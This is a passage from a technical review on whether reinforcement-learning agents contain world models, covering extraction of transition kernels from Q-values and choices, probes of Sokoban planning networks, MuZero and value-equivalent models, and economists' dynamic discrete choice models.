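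The result depends on how the goals are stated. If all states look the same and the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal regardless of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that the theorem might fail if slower success counted for less, since moving at random might no longer be optimal.

Nayebi instead asks what the agent must be able to predict about its future observations. In a simple bet, the agent says whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. The best bet reveals only whether the probability of that observation is above or below 1/2. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, that have all the same best bets but differ in some of the probabilities.

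The solution is to let the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the bet to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% lottery, the bet's probability of winning is roughly 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and δ = 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. The method recovers predictions about observations but may not recover the transition probabilities between hidden states.

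An agent also needs memory to succeed at these bets. Suppose an event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and both histories end with the same observation. An agent that can't tell the histories apart must bet the same way after both, so its average failure rate on this pair is at least 1/3.

These methods can reveal at most the kernel, which doesn't settle every question about cause and effect. Nayebi's example compares two models. In the first, a hidden coin toss alone determines the next state. In the second, the next state depends on whether the toss matches the agent's action. Both models have the same kernel, because each next state has a probability of 1/2 after either action. But if the agent had taken the other action with the same toss, the next state would have been the same in the first model and different in the second.

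### Agents that are competent only in places

An agent may understand some parts of its environment much better than others. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) that agents able to carry out a set of instructions have a partial world model. It covers the combinations of state and action where the action achieves its intended result. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block when it is next to it, but not by making the same movement from across the room.

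Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability p. The agent chooses between exactly r and exactly r+1 successes in N attempts. The larger number is more likely if p is greater than (r+1)/(N+1), so the choices of an optimal agent locate p between two neighboring multiples of 1/(N+1). For δ below 1/2, the error is at most

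1/[2(N+1)(1−2δ)] + δp(1−p)/(1−2δ).

For p = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.055, roughly half that of Richens and colleagues. But its second term doesn't shrink as N grows. With the same p and δ, that term stays at about 0.031, so the older bound is smaller above roughly 240 attempts.

The method also needs a reliable value for the true transition probability. Lu and colleagues certify a transition only if its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. They don't use the true value to calculate the estimate, only to decide whether to trust it. The method is therefore better suited to auditing an agent in a simulator or another environment that the auditor already understands than to discovering unknown dynamics.

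### How demanding the competence conditions are

A common objection to these theorems is that few agents meet their conditions. Batra assumes exact optimal actions for every reward function, and it is unknown how much a finite set of rewards or slightly wrong actions would reveal. Every agent that Richens and colleagues tested failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and their bound was uninformative.

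Lu and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable. They prove that no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth if an agent is not optimal and its action depends only on the goal and the current state. Small disadvantages can compound. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal one to complete each of 300 independent subgoals is only about 5% as likely to complete them all.

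This is less of a problem for the theorem of Richens and colleagues than it might seem, because the theorem only requires a bound on the agent's failure rate for goals up to a chosen depth d. The proof needs even less. The estimate of each transition probability p depends only on the agent's bets about that transition, so an agent could fail at every other goal and still reveal p.

But competence at these bets is an unusual requirement. An agent trained to clean rooms or deliver mail might never have to choose between at most 12 successes and more than 12. Posing these bets is close to asking the agent for the probability directly, and Cifuentes observes that the agent only has to work out which side is more likely and needs no skill at finding its way around. The theorems therefore reveal less about an agent that is good at ordinary tasks but has never faced goals of this kind.

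The observer also can't confirm from the policy alone that the agent is competent. Suppose p is 0.5 but the agent bets as if it were 0.8. Given 25 attempts, it will bet on getting more than 19 successes, an outcome with a probability of only about 0.002. An optimal agent would make exactly the same choices if p were 0.8, so an observer who assumes competence will infer the wrong dynamics. Lu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which an agent that fails at a set of goals in the real environment meets the required standard in a different one. To rule this out, the observer needs other evidence, such as how often the agent achieves its goals.

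## Experiments that extract dynamics from trained agents

The theorems about many tasks require an agent that has nearly exact Q-values or succeeds at unusual goals. Trained agents often meet neither condition, so only experiments can show whether the environment's dynamics can be recovered from them in practice. Some researchers have tried to recover the dynamics using only an agent's Q-values or choices, while others have looked for them inside the neural networks that produce the behavior.

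### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues extract dynamics with a method called P-learning. It reverses Q-learning by keeping a trained agent's Q-values fixed and adjusting a candidate transition kernel until the Bellman equation holds. It also uses the discount factor, the agent's policy and each task's reward function.

The earlier action has a Q-value of 8.1, brings no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 5, with γ = 0.9. If the candidate kernel starts with equal probabilities, it predicts a Q-value of 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, which is 1.35 too low. P-learning moves some probability toward the more valuable state, recalculates the prediction and repeats. If the probabilities still sum to 1, the prediction matches the Q-value when the state worth 10 has probability 0.8 and the state worth 5 has probability 0.2.

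With several tasks, let M again be the matrix of test functions. For one state and action, let p be the candidate's list of next-state probabilities and q the list of Q-values in all tasks. The candidate predicts the Q-values Mp, and one round of tabular P-learning is

new p = p − α Mᵀ(Mp − q),

where α is a small step size. The bracket contains the prediction errors. Multiplying by Mᵀ turns them into changes in p, so if the prediction for a task is too low, states with high test values in that task gain probability. Letcher and colleagues prove that the updates converge to

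M⁺q + (I − M⁺M)p₀,

where p₀ is the starting guess and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. The first term comes from the Q-values. The second is the part of the starting guess that has no effect on the predicted Q-values, and it vanishes if M has full rank. Otherwise, P-learning returns whichever of the best-fitting solutions is closest to the starting guess.

In the earlier three-state example, action a in state 2 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities t, 1−2t and t, and the first task's Q-table is the same for every t. A starting guess of 1/3 for each state already satisfies the Bellman equation, so P-learning stops there and returns t = 1/3, whatever the real t is. If the starting guess is that the agent never leaves state 2, P-learning returns t = 0.

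The tabular update doesn't force p to be a valid set of probabilities. The numbers in the first example would settle at 0.62 and 0.56 if they weren't required to sum to 1. Letcher and colleagues describe a version that restores valid probabilities after every step. For large or continuous state spaces, they replace the table with a neural network. P-learning needs no new experience of the environment, because it draws possible next states from the candidate model. In all their experiments, extraction took less than ten seconds.

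### Results in three environments

FourRooms is a grid of 68 open squares, divided into four rooms with narrow openings between them. Letcher and colleagues used a neural-network version of Q-learning to train agents to reach certain squares, and extracted a kernel from each agent. They then used the extracted kernel to plan for two new goals, which also involved squares to avoid. In the windy version, the agent moves in its chosen direction half the time and at a right angle to it otherwise. In the teleporting version, four squares send the agent to a random square in the diagonally opposite room.

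| Version | Training goals | Assumption about next squares | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | Each move has exactly one next square | Optimal |
| Windy | 4 | The agent stays put or moves to a neighboring square | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | 20 | None | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The deterministic and windy results are consistent with the theory. In the deterministic version, the researchers added random noise to the rewards to break ties. In the windy version, the list of neighbors reduced the number of unknown probabilities for each move from 68 to 5.

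The teleporting result is more surprising, because 20 goals are far fewer than the 68 needed to span the state space. One likely reason is that most moves still lead to a single square. Since probabilities can't be negative, the Q-values identify that square unless its 20 test values are an average of other squares' values, and each added task makes that less likely. The new goals are also a weak test of the teleporting dynamics. In one of them, all four teleporting squares end the episode without reward, so the planner doesn't need to know where they lead.

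Reacher is a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose state is two angles and two angular velocities. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the arm's fingertip to one of four points around its base. The agents' Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Planning in this model gave nearly optimal results for three new goals: a point twice as far from the base, a pair of joint angles, and a pair of angular velocities, even though no reward in training had depended directly on velocity.

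A model extracted from Q-values can be more accurate than the Q-values themselves, because the Bellman equation relates Q-values to one another. If all the Q-values in some region away from the goals were half their true size, the correct next state would still satisfy the equation there.

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to reach four positions and extracted a model of the dynamics from it, with an error of 0.0067. They used this model to plan for new goals, such as climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit. They then trained a second agent to reach four velocities and extracted a model from it too. The two models differed by only 0.00017, which made them about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a few goals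 about some variables tend to encode an accurate model of all the variables involved.

Finally, they trained ten Reacher agents at each of 42 network sizes. The sizes that earned higher returns also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Higher training returns also correlated with better planning for new goals (rank correlation 0.95).

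### How much the extractor contributes

An extracted model can be accurate without being evidence about the agent. If the tasks don't fully determine the dynamics, the extractor's starting guess and built-in assumptions determine the rest, and they may happen to be right.

This concern applies to Reacher. For rewards of this kind, the proof requires targets throughout the state space, while the agents had four. Fewer targets might be enough in some cases, since the proof's condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, but here even perfect Q-values for the four targets could not determine the next state exactly. The optimal value of a state is a power of 0.99 that depends only on how many steps the arm needs to reach the target, and nearby states usually need the same number of steps for all four targets. The extra precision must come from smoothness, either in the agent's network,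 which turns the jumps in value into slopes, or in the extractor.

In both Reacher and MountainCar, the extractor models the dynamics as deterministic. It predicts the next state by adding a correction to the current state. One smooth network produces the corrections for all states, and they start close to zero. These assumptions suit a robot arm or a car, which moves only a little in each step.

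The comparison of 42 network sizes suggests that the agents also contribute to the quality of the extracted models. The extractor was the same for every agent, so it can't by itself explain why some agents yielded better models than others. The models also improved as the agents trained. However, poor Q-values might just pull the extractor away from an already good starting guess. A stronger test would be to train agents in an altered environment, for example with one of the arm's motors reversed, and see whether the extracted model changes to match. Letcher and colleagues don't report such a test.

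They also don't report the score of a model that predicts nothing ever moves. We can estimate it for the standard version of MountainCar, where the position changes by the velocity at each step. If velocities are spread evenly between −0.07 and 0.07, the squared change in position averages about 0.0016. The variance of positions spread evenly between −1.2 and 0.6 is 0.27. If the reported error is relative to this variance, a model that predicts no movement would score about 0.006, roughly the same as the extracted model.

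This makes the similarity between the two MountainCar models harder to interpret. If both extractions had stayed near their common starting guess, the models would also have been almost identical and equally far from the truth. The planning results are evidence against this extreme possibility, because one can't plan a route in a model where nothing moves. But nearly all the error is common to both models, and it could come from the extractor or from the network design and training method that the two agents shared. Extracting models from the same agents with a differently built extractor would help tell these explanations apart.

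### Extracting dynamics from choices

The method of Richens and colleagues depends less on such assumptions. It uses an agent's choices between either-or goals to estimate each transition probability separately, with no starting guess and no preference for nearby states.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where most transitions were impossible. The agents learned from recordings of a random policy, and longer recordings produced more competent agents. For each recording length, they found the greatest goal depth d at which the average failure rate was at most 4%. The average error of the extracted probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d, so quadrupling the depth roughly halved the error. The theorem's error bound shrinks at the same rate, but it guaranteed nothing for these agents because they failed completely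 at some goals.

The experiment shows that good average performance can be enough for extracting the dynamics. It doesn't show that model-free training produces a world model, because an agent that estimated the kernel from the recordings and planned with it would pass the same test.

### Changing what an agent observes

Another way to study a trained agent is to edit its observations. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their model-free agent learned a policy and a network that estimates the value of each state. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. If the network had merely learned to associate diamonds with reward, adding a diamond to the scene should raise the estimated value whether or not the agent had the pickaxe.

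Each scene had four versions: one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither. The version with both had the highest estimated value in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. Scenes with a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, had a higher estimated value than those with an unripe one in 99.3% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

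Other edits suggest that the network uses the agent's possessions as a shortcut for estimating how many rewards are left. Each achievement brings a reward only once, so the value of a state depends on what the agent has already done, but the agent has no memory. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's possessions between early and late scenes, the late-game possessions lowered the estimated value of both scenes in 89.1% of pairs.

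Naderi and colleagues conclude that the network contains an implicit world model. Their results show that its estimates reflect some of the game's rules, even in edited scenes, but these tests can't show whether the network represents what happens after each action. Accurate values for one task are compatible with many kernels, and any accurate value function would rank the diamond scenes correctly.

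### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

Direct evidence of dynamics has to come from the network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network, which was not trained to predict next states, has an internal memory laid out like the board and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

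The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

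Probes face the same objection as P-learning, because a probe might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the agent's solution. Bush and colleagues therefore trained other probes on the raw board, and these did much worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) controls for this differently, by varying the probe's size. A probe with two layers predicted a language model's next move in a grid with 66% accuracy, and one with four layers did no better. If the probe were doing the navigation itself, we would expect the larger one to do better.

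A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes between evidence that information can be decoded and evidence that behavior depends on it. To test for dependence, Bush and colleagues edited the network's activity in puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of puzzles, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% after edits with random patterns. In puzzles with two routes for a box, the edits succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

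These plans are predictions about what will happen if the agent follows its own policy, but a transition kernel also covers actions the agent would never take. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to finding such a kernel by studying the connections in another Sokoban network of the same design. They found that parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction. If the channel for "right" is active at a square, the connections spread that activity to the next square on the right, and so encode where a push to the right takes a box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a path and can travel back along it and erase it. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet.

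Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't only due to the number of channels. Making the path-extending connections 1.4 times stronger enabled the agent to solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks.

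Taufeeque and colleagues call what they found "some components of a transition model". Edits to the path channels changed the agent's next action 88% of the time, compared with 83% for edits based on probes of box movement and 21% for those based on probes of agent movement. They conclude that the earlier probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network's design may have made such a model easier to learn. It applies the same connections at every square, and Sokoban's rules are also the same at every square, so training only had to find one local rule for each direction. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

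In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a Sokoban agent to a team of AI research agents that had no access to the web or to the results of Bush and colleagues. The team recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 main findings. It did well at decoding planned moves but less well at editing them, and it did not discover the search from both ends.

### Telling apart agents that behave identically

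Looking inside agents can reveal differences that no test of their behavior could detect. For example, one agent might look up its Q-values in a table, while another calculates the same Q-values by planning with an internal kernel. P-learning would extract the same model from both, because it uses only the Q-values.

A researcher could tell the two agents apart by editing their memories. In the planning agent, changing the stored destination of one door should alter the Q-values of every state from which the best route uses that door. Reproducing this in the lookup agent would take many separate edits, because changing one table entry alters only that entry.

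Examining an agent's internals could also show which dynamics it plans with. In the three-state example, suppose one agent plans with t = 0 and another with t = 1/2. Their Q-tables for the first task are identical, so P-learning returns its starting guess for both. A researcher who looked inside the agents might find that the first models action a as leading back to state 2, while the second models it as leading to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability.

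Richens and colleagues point out that extracting a model from behavior can underestimate an agent that has a good model but plans badly with it. Probes might still find that model. Richens and colleagues also warn that editing experiments can be circular, because a researcher who edits an agent's representation of the world and expects it to respond competently may already be assuming that the agent has a causal model. The Sokoban studies reduce this risk by comparing their edits with random ones, and Taufeeque and colleagues also trace how the network's connections extend a path from one square to the next.

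## Models trained only to predict values

Some agents plan with an explicit model that they learn only by predicting rewards, values and good actions. Many transition kernels produce the same values, so such a model could be useful for planning and still be wrong about what happens next.

### How MuZero learns its model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced the best-known agent of this kind. MuZero is a program from the company DeepMind that plays board games and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero looks ahead with three functions that it learns from experience:

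- The representation function turns recent observations, such as pictures of the board, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives its value and a policy.

To choose a move, MuZero explores a tree of possible futures by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. It tries actions more often when its predicted policy and values favor them.

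For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and encodes the observations at the start. It then applies the dynamics function to the actions it really took, for K = 5 steps, and adds up the errors in its predictions:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over steps 0 to K,

plus a penalty on large network weights. The reward error compares the predicted rewards with those received. The policy error compares the predicted policy with how often the search tried each action. The value error uses the final result in board games, and in Atari the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them.

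No term in the loss depends on what the next state looked like. The hidden state after three moves doesn't have to match the encoding of the position the game reached, as long as it leads to the right predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

In the three-state example, this kind of training can produce a model that treats a random transition as deterministic. States 1 and 3 are absorbing and have values 0 and 10. In state 2, action a gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities t, 1−2t and t, while action b gives no reward and leads to state 1. Suppose that t = 1/2 and the agent always takes action a. From state 2, it moves to a state with value 0 or 10, which averages 5, and then receives a reward of 0 or 1 per step, which averages 0.5. MuZero's dynamics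 function is deterministic, so it makes a single prediction for each step, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average. A model of the environment with t = 0, in which action a always leads back to state 2, predicts exactly these averages.

This model would be wrong about what happens when the agent takes action a and then b. If the model correctly predicts that b leads from state 2 to state 1, it gives a predicted return of 0.5. The real average return is 5, because b makes no difference once the agent has left state 2.

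MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Atari, it beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 games. Its model of Go also worked in much longer searches than those used in training. With ten seconds per move instead of about 0.1, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the real rules. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations per move.

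### Proper value equivalence

A model is value equivalent to an environment if both give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions of the state. If all policies and all functions are included, only the true environment meets this condition. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposed a weaker condition. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

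For a deterministic policy π with values V_π, a model with the correct rewards and kernel P′ meets this condition if, in every state s,

V_π(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P′(s′|s,π(s)) V_π(s′).

Each policy's equations involve only its own value function and the actions it takes, so many models that ignore parts of the environment can satisfy them.

To show this, Grimm and colleagues split the state into two parts, x and y, where no policy's value depends on y. For example, x might be a robot's position, and y the picture on a screen that affects neither the robot's movements nor its rewards. Suppose a model predicts x correctly but always predicts the same picture, y₀. Since value depends only on position, the model still gives the correct average value for the next state. The environment's values therefore satisfy the model's Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so the model's values match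 the environment's. There is one such model for every possible y₀, and there are others in which the picture changes in arbitrary ways.

The environment has 100 states, from 10 positions and 10 pictures, and 4 actions. Each state-action pair has 99 free transition probabilities. The probabilities of the next positions fix 9 of them, and the other 90 concern only the picture. If the robot can get from any position to any other in one step, at least 36,000 of the kernel's 39,600 dimensions remain free.

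The argument applies to policies that ignore the picture. A robot that turned left whenever the screen showed a cat might do better or worse if the pictures changed differently. But even when the set includes all policies, several models can still predict their values correctly, as in the four-state environments of Letcher and colleagues. Even more models fit if the rewards are learned too. In an example from Grimm and colleagues, the states form a ring, and the only action moves the agent to the next state. A model in which the agent never moves predicts the same values if each state gives a reward of (1−γ) times its value at every step.

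### Why these models still plan well

If a model gives the right value for every deterministic policy, its best policy is also optimal in the real environment. If it weren't, some other deterministic policy would have a higher value in at least one real state and no lower value in any other. Since the model gives both policies their real values, the other policy would also be better in the model, so the first couldn't be the model's best.

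The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value and recommend a worse one.

Grimm and colleagues tested these ideas in a version of Four Rooms with 104 squares, where a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They trained 120 randomly initialized models to match policies' values, and others to match Bellman updates for random functions. The models trained on policies' values varied much more, and many of them still planned well. In one, the agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid, but these errors balanced out and the values were still right.

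This variety helps when a model is too small to represent the whole environment, because a larger set of adequate models is more likely to contain one the agent can represent. The researchers limited the models' capacity and compared two training sets, one with random variations on ordinary policies and one with only deterministic variations. Matching the deterministic variations is a weaker requirement, and the models trained on them produced better plans than the others as capacity shrank.

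Grimm and colleagues also connect the theory to MuZero. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that a constant times MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence for MuZero's current policy. Reducing the loss therefore lowers this bound. The proof relies on the average squared error of individual predictions never being smaller than the squared error of their average. It also assumes that the largest error in the value estimates isn't much larger than the typical one.

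But planning with a model is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model gives correct values for all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to get closer to this condition by also training MuZero's model to predict the values of up to 128 of its past policies. This slightly improved performance across the 57 Atari games (p = 0.044).

### How MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies

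*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) tests whether MuZero's model gives correct values for policies other than its own. The researchers trained agents in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions actually produced.

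The model was accurate for the agent's own policy over a few steps, but its errors grew with the number of steps, even within the length used in training. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error, because the model had been trained less on actions that the agent rarely took. Unlike the errors in the three-state example, these can't be explained by chance, because the environments were deterministic.

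A model that is inaccurate for unfamiliar policies can be of little use for finding better ones. He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the same agents' later, better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less noticeable in Breakout, perhaps because the Breakout test covered only five steps.

The researchers then had agents plan with the learned model, both with and without the policy network, which normally steers MuZero's search toward promising actions.

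| Environment | Agents trained | Search without guidance | Search with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | Worked to some extent, but much worse than with the real dynamics | Better than the policy network alone |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | Failed | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | 20 | Failed | No better than the policy network alone |

He and colleagues conclude that the policy network also keeps the search to actions for which the model is accurate. They suggest that MuZero may succeed more because the model helps it represent values and policies than because it uses the model to find new strategies.

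However, the test was demanding because the researchers evaluated the positions at the end of the search by continuing from them with random actions in the model, instead of using MuZero's value network. Random actions are often unfamiliar to the model. The results from Go also show that this kind of model can support long searches when the policy and value networks guide them.

### How many policies a model needs

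*Generalisation Ability of Proper Value Equivalence Models in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Bratus, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined how the number of training policies affects a model's predictions for new policies. Bratus used the same 104-square version of Four Rooms and trained 1,120 models of various capacities, each on between 4 and 256 random deterministic policies. Half learned to match the policies' exact values. The other half were trained by maximum likelihood, which means they learned to give the real transitions as high a probability as possible.

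With 4 to 16 training policies, the value-trained models predicted the values of new policies worse than the maximum-likelihood models did. With 32 to 256, they predicted them better, although part of the thesis puts the crossover at 64. The value-trained models had almost no error on the policies they were trained on, so with few policies they were overfitting. The difference was largest when the models were also small. Small models can therefore plan well after value training, as the work on value equivalence found, but still predict values unreliably for policies outside the training set.

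Even 256 policies are too few to determine the dynamics. Each policy gives one equation per state, and that equation involves only the action the policy takes there. With four actions, 256 random policies give about 64 equations for each state-action pair, but each pair has 103 free transition probabilities and an unknown reward. The value-trained models could still do well because all the policies were evaluated under the same reward function, so their value functions probably resembled one another. The thesis doesn't test new reward functions.

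The comparison has weaknesses. The maximum-likelihood models received the true rewards, while the value-trained models had to learn theirs. On the other hand, the true kernel minimizes a maximum-likelihood model's loss when the model has full capacity and its training policies cover every action. The errors that remained with many policies therefore probably came from incomplete training, for instance on rarely visited squares, rather than from the objective.

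### Random environments

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic. In a random environment, even a model that can represent chance can learn the wrong probabilities when trained with the usual losses. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* for a family of value-aware losses that includes MuZero's. These losses evaluate a model by the values it predicts.

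A simple loss of this kind draws one next state from the model and another from the environment, and squares the difference between their values. Its average is

(difference between the mean values)² + variance in the model + variance in the environment.

The earlier action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 5 with probability 0.2, so the next state's value has a mean of 9 and a variance of 4. A model with the correct probabilities has an average loss of 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. A model in which the action always leads to the state worth 10 has an average loss of 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. Training therefore favors the second model, even though it overestimates the mean value of the next state.

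Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. The correct model's loss then falls to 4, while the other model's stays at 5. The correction fixes the training of the model but not of the value estimates, which MuZero learns with the same loss. If the model is stochastic, that loss pulls the value estimates of a state's possible next states closer together, even when the model's probabilities are perfect. They therefore recommend training the value estimates separately.

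In 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss generally gave the most accurate values, except when the dynamics were almost deterministic. It also clearly improved MuZero-style training for simulated humanoids but made less difference for simulated dogs.

A deterministic model avoids the problem because its variance is zero. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can predict the average value of the next state exactly, even in a random environment, if the states form a connected continuous space and the values and dynamics vary continuously. For example, if an action leads to states worth either 5 or 10, and the average is 9, there must be a state worth 9, and the model can predict that the action always leads there.

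*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 version of MuZero that adds an explicit chance step between the agent's action and the next state. According to the survey, value-aware learning in general produces a model that predicts values correctly even when it is wrong about the full range of observations.

### Predicting next states or values

An agent may plan better if its model doesn't try to predict next states. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trained agents on recordings to reach chosen goals with simulated robots and in mazes. Its model learns only to predict how many time steps each imagined state is from a goal. In 17 sets of tasks where the agent received the state directly, it succeeded 63.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% for the best model-free method. In 13 sets where it saw only images, it succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 27.5%.

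Hu and Xu also trained the same model to predict next states in its internal representation. This reduced the prediction error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million on four sets of tasks, but success didn't improve on any of them. On one image-based set, success fell from 79.2% to zero because the network had learned to represent all images in a way that was easy to predict but useless for reaching goals. Hu and Xu's model lacked the safeguards that other methods use to prevent this. Success also fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on another set, but a poorly learned representation can't explain that fall, because the model worked with the states themselves and had no representation to learn.

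A model can make a large error in predicting the internal representation without losing information about the next state. The predicted representation can be far from the real one but still give the right distances to many goals. Letcher and colleagues' results show that accurate values for enough goals can identify the next state.

Hu and Xu's model was also most useful close to its training data. Across all 30 sets of tasks, average success rose from 28.0% without planning to 52.1% when they planned with the model and limited the search to actions like those in the recordings. A standard search over all actions lowered success to 10.0%. He et al. found the same pattern in MuZero, where the policy network had to keep the search among familiar actions.

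Training a model to predict its next internal state doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) inspected three agents whose models learn to predict more than values, including TD-MPC2, which learns to predict rewards, values and its next internal state. In a version of Cart Pole, TD-MPC2's predictions ten steps ahead explained 97.4% of the variation in its internal states when it received positions and velocities directly, but only 29.6% when it learned from images, even though it could still control the pole well.

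Another agent, LeWorldModel, trains its model without rewards. Its predictions from images ten steps ahead explained 96.7% of the variation, but it failed at the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that the task requires coordinated actions over a longer period than they measured accuracy for. They present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control requires an accurate model, and don't claim that all such models fail in the same way.

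### When the task changes

An agent that models the environment's dynamics can reuse its model for a new goal or reward function, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out. MuZero's model is harder to reuse. Its hidden states don't have to correspond to real ones, so there may be no way to tell which of them should bring the new reward.

Even if the states correspond, the model may predict the wrong values in a new task. Suppose an agent learned the first task in the three-state example with t = 1/2, but in its model action a always leads back to state 2. The model gives the correct value for the policy the agent learned. The agent then faces the third task from earlier, which rewards being in state 3 and gives a small reward for taking action b. Relying on this model, the agent takes b and receives 0.1, although a is actually worth 4.5.

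## Inferring what people and animals believe about dynamics

People and animals can also act on a wrong model of the world. Researchers who study them can often estimate the real kernel P by recording what follows each action, but they can't observe P̂, the kernel the subject believes. The subject's choices depend on P̂ and the rewards, so the earlier results about recovering P from behavior apply to P̂. If the reward can be any function r(s,a), some reward will fit the choices whatever P̂ is. Every method for inferring beliefs therefore needs extra data or assumptions.

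### Dynamic discrete choice models

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions about schooling, work, fertility and retirement, and to predict how new policies would change them. In a well-known 1987 example, John Rust modeled how Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet's maintenance, decided when to replace the engines. The state is an engine's mileage, the actions are to keep or replace the engine, and the dynamics describe how fast the mileage rises. The reward, which economists call utility, is the negative of the cost.

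The decision-maker also has reasons that the economist can't see, such as a mechanic being ill that week. The model represents these as a random shock ε(a) to the reward for each action, and the decision-maker takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks follow the standard type I extreme value distribution, the choices follow the soft policy described earlier, with λ = 1. The log odds of choosing one action over another then equal the difference between their Q-values.

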